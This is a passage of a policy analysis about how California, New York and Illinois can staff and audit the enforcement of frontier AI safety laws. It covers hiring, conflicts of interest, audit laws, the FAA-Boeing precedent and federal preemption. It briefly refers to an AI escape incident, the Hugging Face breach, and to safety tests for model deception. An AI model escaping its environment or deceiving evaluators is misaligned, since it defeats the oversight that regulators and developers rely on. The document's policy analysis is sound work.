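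California also gets free technical help through a program with Berkeley, Stanford's AI institute and several nonprofits. The governor's office describes the program as a way to modernize services, so it would need a new purpose and confidentiality rules before its experts could help with SB 53.

Another approach is to find people who might not think of applying, since a model evaluator is unlikely to browse California's job site. The Secure AI Project offered, at no cost to the state, to explain the jobs to applicants and help advocate for promising ones. No public evidence shows how many people applied because of the notice or whether any of them got a job. The offer would also do little for someone already rejected because of the form, unless the group could persuade the attorney general's office to look again.

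States have recruited former federal employees too, as Siegel Singh recommended after California's failed algorithm inventory. When the Trump administration halted work at the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, DFS publicly invited the bureau's staff to apply, according to Banking Dive. Those employees know consumer finance, so they would be better suited to most of DFS than to DIGIT. A similar appeal to people leaving federal AI and cybersecurity jobs would be more useful for enforcing the RAISE Act.

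State offices are also competing with each other. New York's ASSET unit will probably need the same kind of people as DIGIT, in the same city, to give the technical help that Crowell & Moring describe. The two offices could advertise together and share a list of good candidates, as California did this year in a pilot that pooled hiring for three job classifications across several departments.

### Do funders and advocates gain too much influence?

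The Secure AI Project cosponsored SB 53 and then offered to recommend people to enforce it. It is reasonable to worry about the group's influence on hiring, because advocates who think catastrophic AI risk is high will tend to recommend people who agree with them, and those people may read a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk" broadly. A developer facing a lawsuit would bring this up.

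The usual defense of an advocacy group's referrals is that the group only recommends candidates, as professors and former employers often do, and the attorney general decides whom to hire. Most people who understand frontier models well enough for the work have been employed by an AI company, an advocacy group or a university lab funded by one of them, so an agency that refused everyone with a connection would have almost nobody left to hire. This is a good defense of referrals, but it would be stronger if the attorney general's office advertised just as actively to engineers, security companies and universities, so that the advocates' candidates had more competition.

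An outside group that pays someone's salary has more influence over them than one that only recommends them for a job, because it can decline to renew the money. It is unconfirmed who pays for CCST's AI advisors. According to Omidyar Network's *Launching the Legislative Academy on AI to support California policymakers*, CCST's broader AI policy work began in 2024 with money from a family fund of Irwin Jacobs, a cofounder of the chip company Qualcomm, and a matching gift from CCST's board chair, Peter Cowhey. Neither is a frontier developer, and there is no evidence that either has tried to influence advice to the state. But an advisor who sits in senior staff meetings can affect decisions even if someone else makes them. CCST should publish the names of the program's funders, and the agencies should apply their ordinary conflict-of-interest rules to its advisors.

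Companies also have influence. Anthropic provides AI tools, training and technical assistance to state and local employees under a partnership that Governor Gavin Newsom's office promoted in the same July announcement. Teaching a clerk to use Claude is fairly harmless, but it would be a mistake for Cal OES to learn how to evaluate safety frameworks from a company that reports to it under one.

Former employees of AI companies are the hardest case because they know the most. Someone who ran a developer's dangerous-capability tests could quickly spot a weak one. They may also give former colleagues the benefit of the doubt, or hope to return to the industry at several times their state salary. New York's Public Officers Law bars former state employees for two years from appearing before their old agency or taking pay for work on matters before it. California restricts many officials more narrowly,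 for one year. Neither rule stops a former DIGIT analyst from joining a developer's research team immediately after leaving, and a stricter rule would make a badly paid job even less attractive.

Because there are so few filings, an agency can manage much of this risk by having two people from different backgrounds, such as a former company evaluator and a university researcher, read each important document. Each would write down a conclusion before seeing the other's. If they disagreed about whether an incident qualified, a manager would know the question was open, regardless of who had recommended or paid for the readers.

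## Can outside auditors and experts do part of the work?

An agency that can't hire enough specialists can pay a consultant for a single case or rely on a university, as New York plans to do with the Binghamton center. The legislature can also require developers to hire outside auditors and send the state the results, as Illinois has done for large frontier developers. California doesn't require these audits, but in September 2026 it passed two laws about the people who conduct them.

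The arrangements differ mainly in who picks the expert and who pays.

| Arrangement | Example | Who chooses the expert | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state hires help for one task | Expert witness in an attorney general's lawsuit | State | State |
| The law makes a company hire an auditor | Illinois SB 315 | Company | Company |
| A company may hire a verifier that the state has approved | California SB 813 | Company | Company |
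| A regulator lets a company's employees approve work on its behalf | Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration | Company | Company |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days to comply, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work, and compares the audits with those required under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

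The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it too, since the statute, as DLA Piper (2026) quotes it, requires the developer to "retain" one. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that an auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. Illinois's emergency-management agency has no general power to write rules under the act, so it can't define "demonstrated expertise" in advance. If a developer hires a weak auditor, the attorney general might have to persuade a court that the audit didn't satisfy the act.

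The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill that also covers the Illinois one, sets out what the auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act;
- any material deviation, with the reasons for it and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry them out;
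- the audit's methods, the information the auditors reviewed, their names and their conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has to provide all the material that the auditors reasonably need.

The auditor assesses whether the developer complies with the act, not how dangerous its models are. Morrison Foerster read the audit as covering the act's requirements for the frontier AI framework. If a developer promises to run a weak test for biological weapons risk, runs it and records the result, an honest auditor can report full compliance. The auditor's recommendations only have to cover how the company ensures compliance, so an auditor who thinks the test is worthless has no duty to say so.

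Within those limits, the audit could be very useful. In the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined the test results and found out which safeguards were in place on the release date. But the auditor would have had to choose between two readings of an ambiguous framework while working for the company that preferred one of them.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, and send both to the emergency-management agency and the attorney general. According to the committee's analysis, both offices have access to the audit reports, but it is unconfirmed whether that includes the redacted passages. If an auditor reports a deviation, someone in the attorney general's office has to decide whether it is serious enough to sue over.

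### California regulates auditors before it requires audits

According to the committee's analysis, earlier versions of four California bills would have required AI audits, but amendments removed the requirement from all four. One was SB 53, which would have had auditors send their results to the attorney general. The others dealt with AI in health care and with companion chatbots. As of July 2026, no such requirement had become law.

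The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups wrote a letter opposing AB 1405, one of the two laws that did pass, in which they called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. Committee staff took this to mean that the main obstacle was the lack of any system for deciding who may audit an AI company and by what standards.

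Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Both assign the work they require to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which includes the Department of Technology.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), GovOps must open it by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that a developer voluntarily hires to check its compliance with SB 53 would therefore have to register. An Illinois audit might also be covered if it examines a framework that the developer also uses in California.

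Registration takes little more than paperwork. An auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a written procedure that names the standards it follows. It doesn't have to pass an examination or prove that it has audited before. The law requires each audit team to collectively have the necessary skills, but GovOps doesn't have to check this before registering the firm. The finished report goes to the company that ordered it, and no one has to send the state a copy.

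AB 1405 is stricter about independence. An auditor can't review work that it helped design, or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at that company in the past 12 months. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version that also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, they can start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

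SB 813 covers a more select group called independent verification organizations, which the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines as auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. GovOps must publish the criteria for choosing them by 1 January 2028. It has to consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A company may pay for its own assessment at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

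These organizations can qualify under SB 813 without doing compliance audits, although CIO Dive describes SB 813 as setting out how they assess compliance with state law. They focus mainly on risk, so they could address what the Illinois audit leaves out, such as whether a developer's tests are any good, but no developer has to hire one.

Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a much stronger reason to do so. In 2025 the bill offered immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), instead presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the signed law, an audit done to a recognized standard is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not settle it. That is a weak incentive, although the Business Software Alliance (2026),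 a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, worried that companies would feel pressure to buy audits for their legal defense.

Until August, the bill would have created an expert state commission on AI safety to write standards for auditors. According to the Business Software Alliance, amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the instruction to write standards. GovOps must now convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

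### Who will run the California laws?

Neither law specifies how many people GovOps should assign, and SB 813 provides no funding. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which analyzes a January version of the bill, lists the likely costs to the Justice Department and the courts as unknown. According to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so GovOps has a year to write the criteria.

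In 2025 GovOps told the Senate Appropriations Committee that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, for building the website, running the program, handling complaints and coordinating enforcement. The governor's budget proposed about $2.8 million for Cal OES and the Justice Department together to carry out SB 53. This comparison makes SB 53 look somewhat cheaper than it should, because the auditor register will cover AI systems of every kind and agencies sometimes estimate high when they don't want a task. Even so, it is hard to argue that registering auditors is cheaper than hiring public staff.

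Auditors' fees are supposed to cover the program's cost. If the program cost $5 million a year and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but a small nonprofit with the right technical skills might not be able to. The legislature could avoid driving such groups away by paying part of the cost or letting GovOps base fees on an auditor's size.

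It is unconfirmed whether GovOps has assigned anyone to either law. Some of the work may go to the Department of Technology, which initially got an inventory of algorithms wrong. Judging whether an applicant's methods for testing a frontier model are sound is considerably harder than compiling that inventory.

### Are there enough auditors?

Perhaps a dozen developers will need an Illinois audit. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that studied the Hugging Face breach, are obvious candidates because they already know how to examine model behavior inside a company. Security firms such as CrowdStrike could check how well a developer protects its model weights. Accounting firms have long tested whether companies followed their own procedures, which is most of what Illinois asks for, but these firms would have to hire or borrow people to meet the requirement for frontier-model safety expertise.

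None of these organizations has published how many people it could assign to such audits, so any estimate of the supply is rough. METR thought that a full inquiry into the Hugging Face breach alone could take weeks or months. If a yearly compliance audit takes five specialists three months, a dozen audits would need the equivalent of 15 full-time specialists, more than the ten positions that California's governor requested for SB 53.

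Fifteen people isn't many for an industry of this size, but most of them would come from the small group of specialists that state agencies, AI companies and research nonprofits already compete for. Audits don't add to that group, at least in the short run, and a private auditor can pay more than a state, so the Illinois requirement could make DIGIT's recruiting harder in 2027.

Requiring auditors to be independent shrinks the group further, because many of its members have worked for or advised a developer. If a nonprofit helped a developer design its tests, California's rule against reviewing one's own work would probably disqualify it from auditing those tests. A firm that audits one developer might also hope to sell consulting to another. With perhaps five or six capable firms and a dozen developers, every auditor would soon have past dealings with several developers.

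Requiring audits by law should increase the supply of auditors over time, since no firm will build a team of frontier-model auditors without customers. Illinois gave the market about 18 months' notice. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that there were too few auditors to require audits, and the Business Software Alliance argued that California shouldn't designate auditors until it had decided which audits to require. If states accepted both arguments, this process would never start.

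The Alliance made a better argument about quality, pointing out in its letter that SB 813 doesn't require a verification organization to have minimum experience, a record of comparable work, outside accreditation or independently validated methods. GovOps may add such requirements, but it will need people who know which ones matter. If it approves a weak organization, a developer can cite the state's approval in court and in advertising.

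### Do audits save public staff?

Audits can save the state a lot of investigating. An attorney general can write a precise subpoena from a report that describes a specific deviation, the company's explanation and the records the auditor examined. Reading a dozen reports a year would take one capable person a few weeks. Without audits, state employees would have to look for the same problems in quarterly summaries and published frameworks, and would miss many of them.

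The savings depend on the quality of the audits, which someone has to check. New York City's hiring-software law also relied on independent audits, and the city agency missed most of the apparent flaws that state auditors later found. The required audits gave the agency more technical documents to review, and it didn't review them properly.

California's register has a similar weakness. GovOps may investigate an auditor when it receives an allegation of a violation, but AB 1405 doesn't require it to inspect auditors routinely. A developer that paid for a favorable audit report has no reason to complain, and the public won't see most of these reports. Allegations are most likely to come from employees of the auditing firm, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation.

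Repeating a few audits each year would be a better check. A state could pick two of the dozen, give its own specialists the auditor's working papers and see whether they reach the same conclusions. Auditors would then have to assume that someone competent might review any of their work. AB 1405 makes this easier by requiring auditors to keep their documentation for ten years. The state would need perhaps two or three experts, fewer than if it audited every developer itself, but they would have to be at least as good as the private auditors.

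### What happened when the FAA relied on Boeing

In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the United States should regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. He wants qualified third parties to test the models and the government to be able to block a release. The FAA is also a well-documented example of a regulator that relied on outside expertise, which it got from the aircraft manufacturers.

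The FAA lets approved manufacturers use their own employees to examine designs and test results on its behalf. Boeing employed and managed the people who did this for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new flight-control software, known as MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

Several official reviews followed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation experts, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. The panel recommended a review of staffing in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. It wanted the office to have enough experienced engineers that the agency wouldn't have to delegate decisions for lack of them.

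In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that FAA engineers hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation also found problems with independence. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf reported potential undue pressure.

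Congress still kept delegation in December 2020, but it tightened the rules, for example by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for it. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, had told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary had also defended delegation as sound in early 2020.

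Illinois's auditors should be more independent than Boeing's employees were, since they will work for separate firms. In other respects the states are worse off than the FAA, which had detailed technical standards, the power to refuse a certificate and far more engineers than any state AI office will have. The FAA still lost track of a critical piece of software. A state that sends its hardest technical questions to auditors and keeps no experts of its own would have little chance of noticing a similar mistake.

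### The case for private auditors

Supporters of private auditing expect it to be faster and better informed than a state office. Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, argued in the January floor analysis that verification organizations could adjust their methods as the technology changed, while ordinary regulation doesn't. It compared them to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the federal government's cybersecurity frameworks and the LEED certificates for green buildings. The first two comparisons are weak because they involve setting standards, not inspecting anyone. LEED is much closer to what California passed, since outsiders assess buildings that owners choose to submit.

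The Hugging Face breach supports the argument better. Investigators from METR and Redwood published findings from inside OpenAI about six weeks after the break-in, but the California attorney general's later subpoena produced, by his account, mostly public information. A company may show far more to an evaluator it invited than to someone preparing a lawsuit, because it has less to fear from the evaluator. Private firms can also hire model evaluators without civil service exams or state pay scales.

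But OpenAI's invitation excluded the performance of its safeguards, which a regulator would most want to know about. An Illinois auditor will be in a stronger position because the act gives auditors a right to the material they reasonably need. That right doesn't depend on the auditor being a private firm, though. Lawmakers could give state employees the same access, but none of the three states has done so. The argument about speed and pay is more convincing, since no change to the frontier AI laws would make state hiring as flexible as a private firm's.

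The Assembly committee describes a stronger form of outside review that Anthropic has proposed. An evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish its own opinion, including whether it disagreed with the developer's risk assessment and whether the redactions were justified. This review would cover the danger the models pose as well as the developer's paperwork, and it would give the state an expert opinion it could act on.

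Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on one developer for its income. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its law. Its legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge and have the state choose the auditor, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. The state would then need at least one or two employees who can judge how good an auditor is.

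## Should states build this expertise or leave it to Washington?

California and New York are each recruiting their own specialists. A single federal office could instead employ them for the whole country. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. But CAISI can't require developers to hand over anything, and by early December 2026 Congress hadn't passed a law transferring the states' work to the federal government.

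### The case for one federal office

The shortage of specialists is the best reason to put the work in one place. Each state office needs people who can judge safety tests covering biological weapons, hacking and deception, while a national team could review each developer's documents once. If a dozen developers each sent four internal-use summaries a year to three states, officials would receive 144 documents, most of them probably near copies of the same 48. Officials in each state would mostly be looking for the same things, because the laws share most of their definitions.

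A developer can send the same file to three offices with little extra work. Conflicting interpretations could be a greater burden, because officials in one state might consider an escape like the Hugging Face breach reportable while officials in another don't. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, raised a similar worry about states' definitions at a Washington panel on 1 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

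CCIA's other arguments are weaker for frontier models. Schruers said inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most, but most frontier duties apply only to large developers. CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate covers state AI laws in general and depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

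The federal government also has information that states lack. Someone judging whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon may need classified facts about weapon design. Some state homeland security employees hold federal clearances, but they would still need weapons scientists to interpret the model's answers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

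Even a defender of state laws can accept part of this argument. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes broad preemption and plans to reintroduce a state bill on safety protocols and incident reports. But he told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and those are most of what the frontier AI laws cover.

### What CAISI has to work with

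CAISI has more technical skill than any state office. Transformer reports that its staff is widely thought to include some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on aligning models at OpenAI. CAISI's funding and legal powers are much less impressive.

| | CAISI | Cal OES | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | $618,000 requested for SB 53 | $9 million to $10.4 million reported, unconfirmed |
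| Staff | Headcount unconfirmed | Two positions requested | One confirmed full-time hire |
| Tests models | Yes, if the developer agrees | No known testing | No known testing; the Binghamton center may do some |
| What developers must send | Nothing | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and registration statements |
| Power to write binding rules | None | Only to recognize equivalent federal reporting standards | The whole act |

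CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If the reported figures for New York are right, the state's office has about as much regular funding as the national one. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer.

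CAISI has also had an unstable year. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the job was still open in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By then the administration had renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a reported plan to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House.

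A good evaluation has little effect if nobody has to act on it. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration used export controls to block the company's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer found that CAISI's results had little influence on that decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders.

Moving the work to Washington wouldn't end the hiring problem either. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July that government has trouble recruiting model testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector. A federal office would still help by reducing the number of specialists the country needs.

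### The case for state offices

California can already enforce legal duties on AI developers, and New York and Illinois will be able to from January. If Congress displaced these laws without replacing them, a developer could keep a critical safety incident secret unless another law required disclosure.

The main federal measure of 2026 doesn't fill that gap. On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord that would leave the companies mostly to police themselves. The Associated Press found that by November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor them. Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to report on AI risks, so its recommendations could arrive around the start of February. It is also supposed to examine how companies and agencies report AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates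 ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

Two large states can also reach every major developer without help from other states. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, where Bonta was able to sue it in a local court. New York requires any large frontier developer that deploys a frontier model in the state to register, wherever its offices are. To avoid the law, a developer would have to give up its customers in New York.

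This argument supports offices in only a few states. A tenth office would receive little that California and New York didn't already have, and it would compete for the same specialists. The number of offices could still grow. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and they think states may move faster than Congress.

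State offices are also some protection against political interference in Washington. A president who dislikes one company, or wants to protect another, can replace CAISI's director or keep its findings secret. Supporters of CAISI's closer ties to the White House hope the ties will bring it more attention and money, and they may be right. Governors also have reasons to please AI companies, but a company that wanted to suppress a bad finding would have to influence officials in several states, some of them elected independently of the governor.

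### Where preemption stands

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. It required the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

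The Justice Department created the AI Litigation Task Force in January. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force may argue, among other things, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it. The second argument looks weak against SB 53, because no federal regulation covers catastrophic risk from frontier models. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that forming the task force doesn't displace any state law.

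The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in April that the California and New York laws "could be prime targets". No federal suit against California's SB 53 is publicly known, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has sued over New York's RAISE Act.

The department did join a lawsuit that the AI company xAI filed in April against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. It argued that the law itself required discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), but that argument doesn't fit SB 53. xAI itself objected to forced disclosures and to Colorado regulating conduct in other states, and a developer could more easily raise those objections against a frontier AI law.

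Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled. The suits may not have been the only reason, but federal pressure can evidently lead a state to give up a law that no court has struck down. In July the Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the commission has no such authority.

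Congress could settle the matter. In March the White House asked it to preempt burdensome state laws, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

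In return, the draft offered stronger federal oversight than any of the three states has. Large developers would have needed a licensed auditor's review every six months and faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would have received $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress passed the draft and provided the money, a separate team of technical experts in each state would be hard to justify.

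Congress has been less generous so far. A House committee approved a bill that would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, though Obernolte thinks it will need closer to $100 million. None of the AI bills the committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Obernolte and Trahan put their rules on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Its original text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws.

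In November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, which would preempt weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that she hadn't released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte.

Any bill that doesn't pass by early January has to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects for a federal minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in place. But their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto such a bill.

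By August, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In September it called for mandatory national rules, but whether it wants them to override state laws is unconfirmed. Its proposal to strengthen SB 53 suggests that it doesn't see state and national rules as strict alternatives.

### What federal standards would leave for the states

In the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, the option to follow a federal standard that Cal OES has approved covers only the section on incident reporting. The rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements are in another section, so state staff would still have to do most of the difficult reading.

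The option also covers federal guidance, which is normally not binding. Suppose CAISI published a voluntary guide to incident reporting that was as strict as California's rules. If Cal OES approved it, a developer that chose to follow the guide would violate SB 53 by falling short of it, so California could give CAISI's work legal force that Congress hasn't. Someone would still have to discover the violation, which would be harder in California than in New York because Cal OES might not receive the reports.

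A federal floor would create different work, because lawyers in each state would have to determine which of the state's rules are more protective than the federal ones, and a developer could challenge their answers. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, it would displace California's 15-day deadline, but Illinois's audit requirement might survive. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, so staff would at least be working with familiar terms.

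Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a federal law should go beyond copying SB 53 nationwide and let federal agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. An agency with that power would need more technical staff than any of the three states has, which is a good argument for setting standards once, in Washington.

### Does the uncertainty discourage hiring?

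The threat of preemption didn't stop California or New York from seeking or hiring staff. After the executive order, California's governor requested ten positions for SB 53, and New York created DIGIT, hired a deputy director and announced an enforcement unit. Both states might have moved faster or asked for more money without the threat, but that is unconfirmed.

A researcher may hesitate to leave a secure job for an office that Congress could make redundant, especially if the new job is at-will. New York's funding is also at risk because DIGIT's charges on developers depend on the RAISE Act. If a court struck down the whole act or Congress preempted it, the office would lose its legal duties and its main source of money at the same time. A state could reassure applicants by guaranteeing them another technology job for a year or two if that happened.

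### Can states share reports and experts?

States could avoid much of the duplication by working together, but their confidentiality rules make this harder. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the attorney general send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". It doesn't mention other states, and a court would probably read "state agencies" as California's own. Cal OES could therefore clearly send an incident report to CAISI, but perhaps not to DIGIT.

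New York's wording is broader. It lets DIGIT share filings with "other governmental entities," which could include Cal OES. As the laws are written, confidential information might flow from New York to California but not back. California's legislature could fix this by adding a few words to SB 53. Until then, Cal OES could ask developers for permission to discuss a filing with New York. Whether the three states have any agreement to share reports or staff is unconfirmed.

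Attorneys general already have experience acting on the same issue across state lines. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT by the time California filed its case. Those suits concern a consumer product with visible victims, so they don't show that states can cooperate on confidential safety documents.

Published documents are the easiest place to start because no secrecy rule applies to them. California, New York and Illinois could divide up a dozen developers' frameworks, with each state examining four in depth and sending its notes to the other two. They could also jointly hire one biologist to review the weapons tests in all twelve. Each attorney general would still decide independently whether to sue.
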